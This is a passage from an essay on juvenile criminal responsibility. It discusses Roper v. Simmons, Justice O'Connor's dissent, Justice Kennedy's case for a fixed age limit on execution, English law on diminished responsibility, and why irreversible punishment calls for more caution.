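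Simmons is an awkward example because he planned the murder rather than killing on a sudden impulse, so his crime was more like Mara's letter than her throw. The planning may show that he could work out how to achieve his aims, without showing that he could judge those aims or resist pressure as well as an adult. But his age doesn't prove that he couldn't. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in her dissent that some seventeen-year-olds are mature enough to deserve the death penalty, and that juries could take account of each offender's youth.

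Kennedy answered that even expert psychologists struggle to distinguish a young person whose crime reflects passing immaturity from the rare one who is beyond reform. He concluded that the law needed a fixed age limit, although some people mature before eighteen and others later. English law is less lenient towards young killers in one respect, because the government did not adopt the Law Commission's proposal that developmental immaturity in defendants under eighteen should count towards diminished responsibility.

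Kennedy and Gee both accepted that experts couldn't reliably measure what they most needed to know about a defendant. Gee concluded that courts should treat every criminal impulse as resistible, while Kennedy concluded that states should spare every young offender from execution. This difference is easier to defend than it looks, because courts can often still confine someone they wrongly excused, to protect the public, but nobody can undo the execution of someone who was too immature to deserve it.
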